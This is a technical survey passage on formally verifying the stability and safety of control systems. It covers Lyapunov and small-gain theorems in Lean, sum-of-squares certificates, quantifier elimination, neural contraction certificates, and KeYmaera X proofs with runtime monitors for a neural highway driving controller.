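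For unbounded sets, the filter definition is stricter than the distance definition. Suppose every point in the plane moves to the right at unit speed, and let K be the horizontal axis. A point that starts at (0, 0.01) stays 0.01 away from K, so K is stable by the distance definition. But the region |y| < e^(−x) is also a neighbourhood of K, and the point leaves it after 4.6 units of time. Every other point off the axis eventually leaves it too, so K is unstable by the filter definition. The two definitions agree when K is compact, and the library's Lyapunov theorem covers only compact sets.

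### Lyapunov's theorem with four hypotheses

The library's online manual gives several versions of the theorem in *Lyapunov functions*. One of them requires a function V from states to real numbers with four properties:

- V is continuous.
- V is zero exactly on K and positive everywhere else.
- V never increases along Φ.
- For some δ₀ > 0, the set of states where V ≤ δ₀ is compact.

Then K is stable. (There is also a mild technical condition on the space of states, which holds wherever distances make sense.)

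For the proof, suppose K is not stable. Then there is a neighbourhood U of K for which no S works.

1. For each n, the set where V < 1/n contains K, and it is open because V is continuous. It is therefore a neighbourhood of K, but it doesn't work as S. So some motion starts in it and later reaches a state yₙ outside U.
2. V never increases, so V(yₙ) < 1/n.
3. Once 1/n is below δ₀, all the yₙ lie in the compact set where V ≤ δ₀. They therefore accumulate at some state y in that set.
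4. V is continuous and V(yₙ) tends to zero, so V(y) = 0 and y belongs to K.
5. U contains an open set around y, so some of the yₙ must be inside U. But all of them are outside it, which is a contradiction.

Unlike Tan and Platzer's proof, the proof never uses continuity of the motion. Theirs relies on a solution having to cross a sphere to leave it, but a state that jumps can skip the crossing. For example, suppose each step replaces x by 1/x and leaves 0 where it is. The function V = x²/(1 + x⁴) has the same value at x and at 1/x, so it never increases, and it is zero only at 0. Yet a state that starts at 0.001 jumps to 1,000. The fourth hypothesis excludes this V because V also tends to zero far away from 0, which makes the set where V ≤ δ₀ unbounded for every δ₀.

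This hypothesis can be inconvenient. With all constants equal to 1, the energy of a pendulum is V = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ, which is zero when ω = 0 and θ is any multiple of 2π. If θ is a real number, these zeros are unbounded, so no set V ≤ δ₀ is compact. The theorem doesn't require the states to form a vector space, so a user can make θ a point on a circle instead, which makes the set where V ≤ 1 compact.

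The manual also has a local version, in which V only needs to be non-increasing inside a compact set. The user must prove separately that motions never leave that set. This version suits equations such as x' = −x + x³, where solutions that start near 0 converge to 0 but those that start beyond 1 go to infinity. In all versions, V must not depend on time.

### The oscillator's ellipses

For the damped oscillator x' = v, v' = −x − v, K is the single state x = v = 0. The function W = x² + xv + v² meets all four conditions. It is continuous because it is a polynomial, and the first section showed that it is positive away from the origin and never increases.

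The set where W ≤ c is a filled, tilted ellipse. It extends √(2c) from the origin along the line v = −x and √(2c/3) along the line v = x. It is closed and bounded, so it is compact.

The ellipses also give an S for each U. If U is the disc of radius 1, the ellipse W < ½ just fits inside it, and a motion that starts in the ellipse stays there. The ellipse contains the disc of radius 1/√3 (about 0.58), which is the δ from the first section.

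The library also has theorems for proving convergence. For W, a theorem for strictly decreasing functions applies because W' is negative everywhere except at the origin. For V = x² + v², one needs the library's version of LaSalle's principle. Its main condition is that the motion from every state outside K reaches, at some time, a state where V' is not zero. The oscillator meets this condition because the mass never stays at rest away from the origin.

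### Where the motion comes from

The user supplies the motion Φ. In *The exponential contraction flow in 1-d*, Doll and Shames work through x' = −rx, whose motion is Φ(t, x) = e^(−rt)x. With V = x², V along the motion is e^(−2rt)x², which doesn't increase if r ≥ 0. They prove that 0 is stable for r ≥ 0 and that all solutions converge to it for r > 0. The proof has no gaps, and it needs no existence theorem because the formula gives a state for every t. For the oscillator, Φ can be written with Mathlib's matrix exponential.

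Most differential equations have no known formula for their solutions. The library has versions of Lyapunov's theorem for x' = f(x) that let the user check V' ≤ 0 with the chain rule, without solving the equation. But these versions still assume a Φ that satisfies the equation, and Mathlib's existence theorem provides one only for a short time. This is why Doll and Shames say that a complete stability proof for a general differential equation is currently impossible, even though they can prove that x' = −rx is stable.

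A stability theorem can also take the solution as a hypothesis. Morrison states such a theorem as a challenge for AI provers in *Linear ODE with negative-real-part eigenvalues is asymptotically stable*. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, and x(t) satisfies x' = Ax for all t > 0, then x(t) tends to zero. Four AI systems, including Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed Prover, proved it in Lean in May 2026. The theorem covers the oscillator, whose eigenvalues have real part −½. A theorem of this form is vacuous if the equation has no solution, but linear equations always have one.

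### Testing the hybrid claim

The state may jump as long as V doesn't increase, so the theorem does apply to some hybrid systems. Take the two spiralling modes from the section on dL, where each mode is stable but switching too often makes the state grow. Suppose the controller switches exactly every 3 units of time. The full state then consists of x, y, the current mode, and a clock c that runs from 0 to 3 and restarts at each switch. Let

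V = e^(c/4) · (2x² + y²) in mode A,  V = e^(c/4) · (x² + 2y²) in mode B.

Between switches, the bracket decays as e^(−t/4) while the clock factor grows at the same rate, so V is constant. At a switch, the clock factor drops from e^(3/4), about 2.12, to 1. Changing to the other mode's bracket at most doubles the bracket's value, so V decreases. V is zero when x = y = 0, whatever the mode and clock reading, so K is a set of states rather than a single point. The theorem shows that K is stable.

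However, the user must build Φ by joining solutions of the two modes, and then prove the claims about V for the joined motion. In KeYmaera X, a user writes the controller as a hybrid program and the prover derives the conditions from it. Doll and Shames's library has no language for such programs, so if a controller may accelerate only when a test succeeds, the user has to work the test's effect into Φ by hand.

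Nondeterministic choice is even harder to handle, because Φ gives only one state for each starting state and time, while a controller that may switch at any moment after 3 time units has many possible motions. One could apply the theorem to each switching schedule separately, but then S might depend on the schedule and could get smaller and smaller from one schedule to the next.

A user could work around this because the theorem requires times to have an order but doesn't require every two times to be comparable. Each "time" could be a pair of a schedule and a clock reading, comparable only within the same schedule, with one added starting time that comes before all of them. Φ is then a function again, and the theorem gives one S for all schedules. The user still has to construct the motion for every schedule.

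Doll and Shames cite a more natural approach, from Bin and Angeli's *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (2025). It uses set-valued maps, which take a starting state to a set of possible states. A system is stable if, for every neighbourhood U, the starting states from which every possible motion stays in U also form a neighbourhood. A Lean version of this definition would fit the looser thermostat and dL's control envelopes much better than Φ does.

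The bouncing ball from the first section causes a different problem because it makes infinitely many jumps in a finite time. If the bounces end after 5 seconds, Φ still needs a value at 6 seconds, so the user has to choose one. The sensible choice is to leave the ball on the ground, but the user must add this to the model because it doesn't follow from the rule for bounces.

The hybrid claim is also limited to Lyapunov stability. The manual's convergence theorems, including LaSalle's principle, require a Mathlib flow over all real times, which must be continuous and run backwards as well as forwards. They therefore don't apply to the switched system above, even though it converges. They don't apply to x' = −x³ either, for the same reason that Cohen and Rouhling's first version in Coq didn't.

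The manual's chapter *Basics* defines another kind of motion, for systems that depend on time, and explicitly allows discontinuities. But its rules relate any two times in either order, so going from one time to another and back must return every state to where it was, which makes every jump reversible. The glucose controller in the Isabelle section breaks this requirement because it raises every low reading to the same level, and the earlier reading can't be recovered from that level. Many hybrid systems contain resets like this. The Lyapunov theorem can handle them because it doesn't require Φ to follow these rules.

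### Signals and gain

Lyapunov's theorem is about a system left to itself. The library's other half is about systems that receive input signals, such as commands or disturbances, and produce output signals. Let ‖u‖ be the size of a signal u up to a time T, measured by an Lᵖ norm. A system H has finite gain if there are constants γ and β such that

‖Hu‖ ≤ γ‖u‖ + β

for every input u and every T. The constant γ is the gain and β is the bias. For example, the library proves that multiplying a signal by a bounded function has finite gain.

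If the output of one system is the input of a second, their gains multiply. With gains 0.5 and 0.8 and biases 1 and 2, the combined output is at most 0.8(0.5‖u‖ + 1) + 2 = 0.4‖u‖ + 2.8. The Lean proof is a few lines long.

A feedback loop is harder because each system's output affects its own later input. Let e₁ and e₂ be the signals that enter the systems H₁ and H₂, and let u₁ and u₂ be signals from outside:

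e₁ = u₁ − H₂e₂,  e₂ = u₂ + H₁e₁.

H₁ might be a motor and H₂ its controller. The two gain conditions give

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ + β₂,  ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖u₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖ + β₁.

Substituting the second into the first gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖ + ‖u₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂ + γ₂β₁.

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, we can collect the ‖e₁‖ terms on the left and divide:

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖u₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂ + γ₂β₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

The bound for e₂ is the same with the indices exchanged. This is the small-gain theorem.

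For gains 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.4 and the factor 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.67. If the biases and u₂ are zero and u₁ has size 3, then e₁ has size at most 5 and e₂ at most 2.5. The bound of 5 is the sum 3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …, as if the disturbance went round the loop and returned at 40% of its size each time.

The bound is exact if H₁ multiplies by 0.5 and H₂ by −0.8, since the feedback then reinforces the disturbance. If H₂ multiplies by +0.8, the feedback opposes the disturbance and e₁ has size only 3/1.4, or about 2.1. The theorem gives the same bound in both cases. It also gives no bound for gains 2 and 0.8, whose product is 1.6, although a loop with opposing feedback can be stable at those gains. Doll and Shames next aim to formalise theorems about passivity, which can use the fact that a system doesn't generate energy.

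The step that collects the ‖e₁‖ terms is valid only if ‖e₁‖ is finite. If it is infinite, both sides of the preceding inequality are infinite, so the inequality holds but gives no bound. This is why signals are measured only up to a time T, and why the previous section uses local Lᵖ signals. The constants in the bound don't depend on T.

### Relations instead of functions

*Towards Formal Proofs of Feedback Control Theory* (Jasim and Veres, 2017) proves the same bound in Isabelle, following Khalil's textbook. It assumes that the loop is well-posed, meaning that for each pair of outside signals u₁ and u₂ there is exactly one set of signals inside the loop.

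Doll and Shames drop this assumption. They treat the loop as a relation, the set of all pairs (u, e) that satisfy the loop equations. They prove that every such pair obeys the bound if its signals have finite size up to each T. An input may belong to one pair, several pairs or none.

Suppose H₁ halves its input, and H₂ is a relay that outputs 1 when its input is at least zero and −1 when it is negative. If we measure signals by their largest absolute value, the relay has gain 0 and bias 1. With no outside signals, e₁ must be −1 whenever it is at least zero and 1 whenever it is negative, which is impossible. If we reverse the relay's sign, e₁ = 1 and e₁ = −1 both satisfy the equations. Doll and Shames's theorem applies to both loops, unlike Jasim and Veres's, which applies to neither, and it correctly bounds both solutions of the second loop by 1.

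In the first loop the theorem is vacuously true for zero input. Because the theorem no longer assumes that solutions exist, a loop with no possible behaviour can count as stable, and someone who builds a controller still has to show that the loop has solutions. But they can now prove stability separately, which is useful in Lean because proving that a loop has solutions often requires an existence theorem for differential equations that Mathlib doesn't have.

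The small-gain theorem still requires H₁ and H₂ to be functions. The definition of a loop would also allow them to be relations, which could describe a component with unpredictable behaviour.

The library keeps the small-gain theorem and Lyapunov's theorem in separate folders. Bin and Parisini (2023) define one abstract notion of stability that covers equilibria, sets and input-output systems, and prove a small-gain theorem for it by hand. A Lean version might let users analyze a controller's internal state and its response to disturbances in one proof.

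### Is Lean the better place for this?

Doll and Shames argue that Mathlib is a single source for most mathematical objects, so nobody has to choose between several versions of the real numbers. This is an advantage over Coq in 2017, when Cohen and Rouhling had to connect libraries that didn't fit together. Doll and Shames had to fill some gaps but didn't have to build an analysis library first. Since 2017, MathComp-Analysis has given Rocq users a common base, and Isabelle users have long had one. Isabelle's library also has more of the material on differential equations that a stability proof needs.

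They also value Mathlib's abstraction, which lets one proof cover points, sets and different kinds of time. Other proof assistants also use filters. Rouhling reported "pervasive use of filters" in his Coq work in 2018, and Yin and Kudryashov note that Isabelle's work on differential equations uses them. Doll and Shames add a stability theorem at this level of generality. A user of Isabelle or Rocq could prove the same theorem, and the proof is short.

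The smaller trusted base is an advantage over KeYmaera X but not over Isabelle or Rocq, which also check proofs in a small core. The comparison with KeYmaera X is also not like for like, because KeYmaera X calls an outside solver mostly to settle inequalities about a particular system, and the Lean library leaves those inequalities to the user. Proving them takes one line for the oscillator, but for the six-variable example that Tan and Platzer checked, a Lean user would have to find a proof by hand or with another tool.

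The library's examples are still small. Besides the example x' = −rx, Doll and Shames prove stability at the lowest-energy state of a system that conserves energy, such as a frictionless spring. They haven't yet published a proof about a car, a robot or a controller with several modes.

Other Lean projects are appearing alongside it, including the two small collections of control proofs that Mejari and colleagues mention. LeanDojo's *Stability of dynamical systems* has its own definitions for discrete-time systems, including Lyapunov stability and several kinds of stability under inputs. It also has numerical checks for concrete systems, but these use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and prove nothing unless a separate theorem connects them to a certified bound. Doll and Shames want a single library for all of control theory, as Mathlib is for mathematics. For now, anyone combining results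 from these projects must first prove that their definitions of stability agree.

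## Finding Lyapunov functions and checking them

To apply Doll and Shames's stability theorem, the user must find a Lyapunov function V and prove the inequalities for V and V'. For polynomial systems, numerical software can often find V along with evidence that a proof assistant can check.

### Sums of squares

A sum of squares is never negative, so the identity

x² + xv + v² = (x + v/2)² + ¾v²

proves, as in the first section, that the damped oscillator's Lyapunov function W is positive away from the origin.

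Software finds such identities by working with matrices. W equals zᵀGz, where z is the column vector with entries x and v, and G has the rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). For polynomials of higher degree, z also contains products such as x² and xv, and many matrices G can give the same polynomial. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when at least one such G has no negative eigenvalues. For W, the eigenvalues are ½ and 3/2.

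Semidefinite programming searches numerically for matrices that satisfy given linear equations and have no negative eigenvalues. The coefficients of V' depend linearly on those of V, so one can search for V, a matrix for V and a matrix for −V' at the same time.

The solvers round their numbers, which can break the proof. Suppose the right answer is x² − 2xv + v², which is (x − v)², but the solver returns −2.000001 instead of −2. The new polynomial is negative at x = v = 1, so it isn't a sum of squares.

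Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates*, deal with rounding by first setting aside a small reserve of squares. For W, with a reserve of 0.1(x² + v²), the method works like this:

1. Subtracting the reserve from W leaves 0.9x² + xv + 0.9v².
2. Suppose the solver's approximate answer for this is (0.95x + 0.53v)² + (0.79v)².
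3. The error is −0.0025x² − 0.007xv − 0.005v². Adding the reserve to it gives 0.0035(x − v)² + 0.094x² + 0.0915v².

The squares in steps 2 and 3 add up to exactly W. If the error is too large for the reserve, the algorithm starts again with higher precision. The method doesn't work for (x − v)², which can't have a reserve because it is zero wherever x = v.

Some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares. A famous example is H = x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ − 3x₁²x₂² + 1, which appeared among the Isabelle benchmarks. Multiplying H by x₁² + x₂² + 1 gives a sum of squares, so a search that allows such multipliers can prove that H is nonnegative.

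The matrices also grow quickly. For a polynomial in ten variables, G has 66 rows and 2,211 independent entries at degree 4, and 286 rows and 41,041 independent entries at degree 6. Devadze and colleagues put the limit of the available solvers at a few thousand variables.

### Three systems in Minlog

Devadze and colleagues checked their certificates in Minlog, a proof assistant designed for extracting programs from proofs. Their first system is

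x₁' = −x₁³ + x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ − x₂.

The search returned V = 1.115(x₁² + x₂²), for which −V' = 2.23(x₁⁴ + x₂²). Both are zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, which proves that the origin is asymptotically stable. The factor 1.115 from the numerical search is arbitrary, and x₁² + x₂² works just as well.

Minlog's mathematics is constructive, so a proof that V is positive has to include a program that computes a lower bound on V from a lower bound on the state's distance from the origin. For V = x₁² + x₂², if one coordinate has absolute value at least 2^(−p), then V is at least 2^(−2p). Minlog extracted the program for this example from its proof.

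The second system has three variables:

x₁' = −x₁³ − x₁x₃²,  x₂' = −x₂ − x₁²x₂,  x₃' = −x₃ − 3x₃/(x₃² + 1) + 3x₁²x₃.

The paper misprints the third equation, but its certificate fits this version. Here V is 5.5489x₁² + 4.1068x₂² + 1.7945x₃². Multiplying −V' by x₃² + 1 clears the denominator and gives a sum of ten squares, with whole numbers of up to 21 digits in the coefficients. Devadze and colleagues conclude that the system is stable. The squares are all zero at once only at the origin, so the certificate would also prove asymptotic stability.

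The third system moves in steps, from (x, y) to (y/(1 + x²), x/(1 + y²)). V = x² + y² never increases, which proves stability. The system isn't asymptotically stable, because a state at (1, 0) moves to (0, 1) and back forever.

The Minlog proofs cover the inequalities. Devadze and colleagues rely on Khalil's textbook for the step from the inequalities to stability. Doll and Shames proved that step in Lean.

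### Deciding polynomial inequalities

If a search for squares fails, the inequality may still be true. Real quantifier elimination always gives an answer. It rewrites a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers as an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". For example, it turns "x² + bxv + v² ≥ 0 for all x and v" into b² ≤ 4. If every variable has a quantifier, the result is "true" or "false". Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can do this for every such statement.

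Quantifier elimination can also be used to look for V. For any fixed degree, it can decide whether a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function of at most that degree near the equilibrium, as Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) point out in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*.

James Davenport and Joos Heintz showed in 1988 that the worst-case running time of real quantifier elimination is doubly exponential in the number of variables. A function such as 2^(2ⁿ) is 16 for n = 2 and 65,536 for n = 4, but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. This is why KeYmaera X, which leaves such questions to outside solvers, can finish the braking car proof immediately but get stuck on a larger model.

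Cyril Cohen and Assia Mahboubi proved a complete procedure for real quantifier elimination correct in Coq in 2012, and Katherine Kosaian, Yong Kiam Tan and Platzer did the same in Isabelle in 2023. Neither is fast enough to replace Mathematica. Isabelle also has a verified method for eliminating variables that appear only linearly or quadratically, which covers many questions about braking distances.

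Users of Lean and Rocq mostly rely instead on incomplete tactics, which can fail on true inequalities, but the kernel checks every proof they find. Lean's nlinarith multiplies known inequalities together, adds some squares, and looks for a combination that proves the goal. It proves x² + xv + v² ≥ 0 if the user suggests the squares of x + v/2 and v. Rocq's nra works similarly, and its psatz calls an outside semidefinite solver and then checks the squares it returns.

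### Stable systems with no polynomial certificate

A search for a polynomial V can also fail because there isn't one. Take

x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y.

Every solution converges to the origin. To prove it, let V = ln(1 + x²) + y² and write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

−V' = 2(s − sy + y²) = 2(y − s/2)² + 2s − s²/2,

which is positive away from the origin.

No polynomial can replace the logarithm. A solution that starts at (10, 20) reaches (e¹⁸, 2) after 2.3 units of time, so x grows from 10 to about 66 million before it shrinks. In general, a solution from (k, 2k) reaches (e^(2(k−1)), 2). V would have to be smaller at the second point than at the first, but as k grows, a polynomial V increases exponentially at the second point and only polynomially at the first. Ahmadi and El Khadir show in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) that a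 ratio of polynomials can't replace the logarithm either.

The difficulty disappears near the origin. The derivative of x² + y² is −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative wherever y < 1, except at the origin. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, a 2013 survey of such questions, cites a theorem of Matthew Peet that explains why this is common: if a polynomial system converges exponentially near its equilibrium, it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions.

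Without exponential convergence, polynomials can fail even locally. Liu and Fitzsimmons's example is

x' = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,  y' = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

This system is homogeneous, meaning that every term has the same degree. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, it becomes r' = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ) and θ' = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others. It can get 34 times further away before it turns inwards, but a full turn multiplies r by e^(−2π), or about 0.002. No polynomial V fits this motion, but a ratio of polynomials does:

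V = (x² + y²) · ((x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²))⁵.

Liu and Fitzsimmons also proved their main result in Lean. Their example disproves the conjecture that homogeneous stable systems always have polynomial Lyapunov functions. Ahmadi and El Khadir had already proved that such systems always have rational Lyapunov functions of the form p/(x₁² + … + xₙ²)^r, where p is a polynomial, and that semidefinite programming can find one.

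### No algorithm decides stability

Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) proved in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that no algorithm can determine, for every homogeneous polynomial system with rational coefficients, whether all solutions converge stably to the origin. They generated the original results and a Lean formalization with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026. The Lean proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's standard axioms.

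The proof translates each computer program into a system that is stable exactly if the program halts. An algorithm for stability would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The translation has four steps:

1. **From the program to an equation.** A classical theorem turns the program into polynomial equations that have a solution in whole numbers exactly if the program halts.
2. **From the equation to an average.** Shevchenko and colleagues build a function of several angles as an infinite sum of waves. Every wave averages to zero except those that correspond to solutions, so the function's average is nonzero exactly if a solution exists.
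3. **From the average to a differential equation.** A polynomial system computes this function while the angles advance at speeds such as √2 and √3. Because of these speeds, the angles eventually come close to every combination, and the average over time equals the average over all angles. Further variables detect motions that don't carry out the intended computation.
4. **From the differential equation to stability.** Another set of variables keeps a running total. If the program halts, the total drifts off to a region where the system moves towards the origin. If it never halts, some motions stay where the system moves away.

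Step 4 uses a criterion that Liu and Fitzsimmons's example illustrates. In a homogeneous system of degree above one, the state's distance r from the origin affects how fast its direction changes, but not the path the direction follows. The system is stable if and only if the growth rate of r has a negative long-run average for every possible motion of the direction. In the example, the growth rate −1 + 5cos 2θ rises as high as 4 but averages −1.

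The resulting system has a high odd degree, 2k + 1. To reduce the degree to three, Shevchenko and colleagues introduce a new variable for every product of k old ones. The rate of change of such a product has degree 3k, so it is a combination of products of three new variables. An extra term controls the new states that don't correspond to any old state.

A given certificate can still be checked, because once p and r are known, Ahmadi and El Khadir's conditions are polynomial inequalities, which quantifier elimination can decide. One can also search for a certificate by trying r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, checking each time whether a suitable p exists. This search ends for every stable system but runs forever for an unstable one, and the theorem implies that no algorithm can compute from the coefficients a value of r at which it is safe to stop.

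The theorem also applies only above some very large number of variables, which Shevchenko and colleagues didn't calculate. With one or two variables the problem is decidable, and with three it is open. An engineer with a six-variable robot will be limited by the amount of computation quantifier elimination needs long before undecidability matters.

### From reachable sets to KeYmaera X proofs

Numerical tools can also find certificates for safety. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) start with a set of states and permitted control actions. If the system starts in this set, it must stay safe until the controller next runs, and the controller must then have another permitted action. Hellwig and colleagues prove in dL that these two conditions give safety for runs of any length, so the conditions only need to be checked over a single sampling period.

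The sets are zonotopes, which consist of all points c + Gλ where every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. The columns of G are the generators. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A fast numerical tool computes the set, and the user converts its numbers to fractions.
2. KeYmaera X proves that the motion during one period stays close to a polynomial, within a stated error.
3. A rule encloses that polynomial and its error in a new zonotope.
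4. A final check shows that the new zonotope lies inside the required one.

Quantifier elimination is too slow for step 4, because these zonotopes typically have ten to twenty generators, and each generator adds a variable. Hellwig and colleagues instead use a witness consisting of a matrix Γ and a vector β. The zonotope c + Gλ lies inside b + Hμ if HΓ = G, Hβ = b − c, and the absolute values in each row of [Γ β] sum to at most 1.

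For example, let H be the identity matrix, which gives the square with corners (±1, ±1). Let the columns of G be the generators (½, ½) and (½, −½), which give a diamond. If both shapes are centred at the origin, then Γ = G and β = 0 work, because the absolute values in each row of Γ add up to 1. For larger problems, a linear program finds the witness in floating-point arithmetic. A relaxed version of the rule lets the fractions satisfy the equations with small errors.

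Hellwig and colleagues tried this on a point mass and a jet engine model, but in both cases they checked step 4 by looking at a plot, although their rule could have provided a proof. The proved enclosure for the point mass also leaves out disturbances. A disturbance can change the velocity by 0.01 m/s in one 0.1-second period, but the stated error bound allows only a ten-millionth. The two examples show how the parts fit together, but neither gives a complete proof.

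### Neural certificates

A neural network can represent V. Training pushes V' below zero at sampled states, and a solver then searches for a state where V or V' has the wrong sign. If an exhaustive search finds none, V is a certificate. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that such exact methods are hard to scale to many variables and deep networks.

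Bound propagation is faster. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range that is certain to contain the output of each layer. The ranges can be much too wide, because the simplest version doesn't track when two terms depend on the same variable. If x lies between 0 and 1, it gives x − x the range from −1 to 1. Near an equilibrium, V' is close to zero, so even a slightly too wide range includes positive values, and a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium needs a separate argument.

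Harapanahalli and colleagues use a contraction metric, which compares any two solutions rather than one solution with an equilibrium. For the damped oscillator, the distance between two solutions, measured by √W, shrinks as e^(−t/2). A contraction metric is useful for a drone that has to follow a planned path. For a nonlinear system, the matrix that defines distance may have to vary with the state. In their work, one neural network supplies this matrix and a second is the controller.

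One way to prove contraction is to show that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues anywhere in a region. Whether bound propagation can show this may depend on how the matrix's formula is written. In a one-variable example, it gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 for one version of the formula and −5 to 0 for an equivalent version, so only the second proves contraction.

For a quadrotor with ten state variables, bound propagation gives a range for each of the matrix's 100 entries. Testing every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or more than 10³⁰. A theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Harapanahalli and colleagues split the region, which covers roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees, into 100 pieces. They trained and checked both networks in under 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

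The guarantee is loose. The learned distance shrinks as e^(−0.1t), but it can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to about 7, so the theorem guarantees no improvement in ordinary distance for almost 20 units of time. The theorem also requires a tube around the planned path to stay inside the region. Some simulated flights left the region and came back. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave a proof that flights stay inside to future work, and they don't account for rounding errors in the software.

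A proof assistant could replay this check, but the software would have to export its bounds for each neuron, and a verified checker would have to confirm them using exact fractions or rounding that always widens the range. The controller is easy to state exactly because the network's weights are binary fractions. Rocq's interval tactic can already prove bounds of this kind for the sines and cosines in the quadrotor's equations.

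The 100 pieces and 1,024 combinations give 102,400 matrices, although half are duplicates because reversing all the signs in Rohn's formula gives the same matrix. A sum of squares can certify that each matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Rohn's theorem has a short proof, but the contraction theorem needs a theory of distances that vary with the state. If the kernel were fast enough, it could do the checking itself. Otherwise, users would have to trust a compiled checker, as they do with Qian and Platzer's.

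## A neural highway driver checked with KeYmaera X

The proof for the braking car covers every controller that stays inside its control envelope, including a neural network. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) try this idea on a simulated highway in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. Their problem comes from the ABZ'25 case study, a public challenge that provides a written specification, the highway-env simulator and ready-made neural networks. These networks learned to drive by reinforcement learning, trying actions in the simulator and favouring those that earned a high reward.

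### Two cars in one lane

The model has two cars on a straight lane. Let x and v be the position and speed of the car that the network drives, and y and w those of the other car. Both cars have length L, so they collide if their positions are less than L apart. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit V.

The braking car had to stop before a fixed obstacle, but here the other car can brake or accelerate at any moment. The controller's reaction time can also vary, though it must run at least once every T seconds. When the controlled car brakes, it decelerates at a rate between b and B, where B is also the other car's maximum braking rate.

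Suppose the network's car is behind. In the worst case, the other car brakes at B until it stops. If the network's car brakes too, it stays clear if

x + v²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B),

which compares the two stopping points. It is enough to compare these and the starting positions. Since the rear car never brakes harder than B, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped.

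If the controller chooses an acceleration a instead of braking, it needs the same extra distance as the braking car did, (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT). Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b and B are both 5 m/s², T is 1 second and L is 5 m:

| Action | Distance needed between positions |
|---|---|
| Brake | more than 5 m |
| Keep the same speed | more than 35 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | more than 70 m |

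If the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop instead of 90 m, which adds 60 m to each of the first two distances and more to the third. The envelope has a separate condition for a car that brakes gently and stops before the controller next runs.

When the network's car is in front, the danger is that the other car accelerates into it. Prebet and colleagues reuse the same calculation from the viewpoint of an observer moving at speed V. To this observer, both cars are moving backwards and a car that accelerates to V is braking to a halt, so the safe fallback is to accelerate.

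The theorem assumes that the cars start at least L apart, that the fallback would still prevent a collision, and that the controller is about to run. Under these assumptions, the cars are at least L apart after every run of the model. The model's loop can repeat any number of times, so the guarantee holds for trips of any length (infinite-horizon safety). The constants stay symbolic. KeYmaera X checked the paper's eight proofs in about three minutes and spent 60% of that time on real quantifier elimination.

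### From an envelope to a test

To apply the theorem to a particular controller, we must know that the controller's actions lie within the envelope. ModelPlex, a part of KeYmaera X, turns a proved envelope into an arithmetic condition on a single control step. The condition relates the values before the step to the values after it, which are marked with a plus sign. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe ModelPlex in detail in *ModelPlex*.

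Prebet and colleagues explain it with a toy car at position p > 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly, at least every T seconds, and has to keep p positive. The envelope is v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0), where v := * gives v an arbitrary value. ModelPlex starts from the claim that some run of the envelope leads from the old values to the new ones:

⟨v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)⟩ (v = v⁺ ∧ p = p⁺).

The axioms of dL then remove the program. The arbitrary value has to be v⁺, and the test has to succeed for it, which leaves

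p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p.

The full condition also requires the controller to reset its clock. If T is 0.5 seconds and the car is at p = 2 m, every velocity above −4 m/s passes. A computer can evaluate such a condition almost instantly, and KeYmaera X proves that the envelope allows any action that passes it.

### Monitors and shields

One way to use the condition is to test every action while the car is driving. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a tool for this in *VeriPhy*. In each cycle, an untrusted controller proposes an action. If the action fails the test, a proved fallback, such as braking, replaces it. A second monitor compares the next sensor readings with the model of the physics and signals an error if they don't fit.

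VeriPhy also compiles the monitor to machine code, with proofs in KeYmaera X, Isabelle and HOL4, another general-purpose proof assistant. Computers round numbers, so the compiled monitor calculates with intervals and uses the fallback whenever an interval leaves the result uncertain. The trusted base includes the cores of Isabelle and HOL4 (about 12,000 lines), the translation of definitions between them, a handwritten parser and the arithmetic solver. The pipeline needs both a specialised logic and general proof assistants, because KeYmaera X can't reason about machine arithmetic and HOL4 had no theory of hybrid systems.

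Always braking after a failed test can be needlessly cautious, because the network's second choice might have been safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed a shield that gives the learning program a list of safe actions at each decision. Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, uses ModelPlex to decide which actions are safe and takes the one the network ranks highest. Suppose the two cars in the table are 50 m apart, and the network ranks accelerating first, keeping its speed second and braking third. VeriPhy brakes, whereas the shield keeps the speed. A shield can also work during training.

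Both methods use only the network's outputs, so the network can be of any size.

### Checking the network in advance

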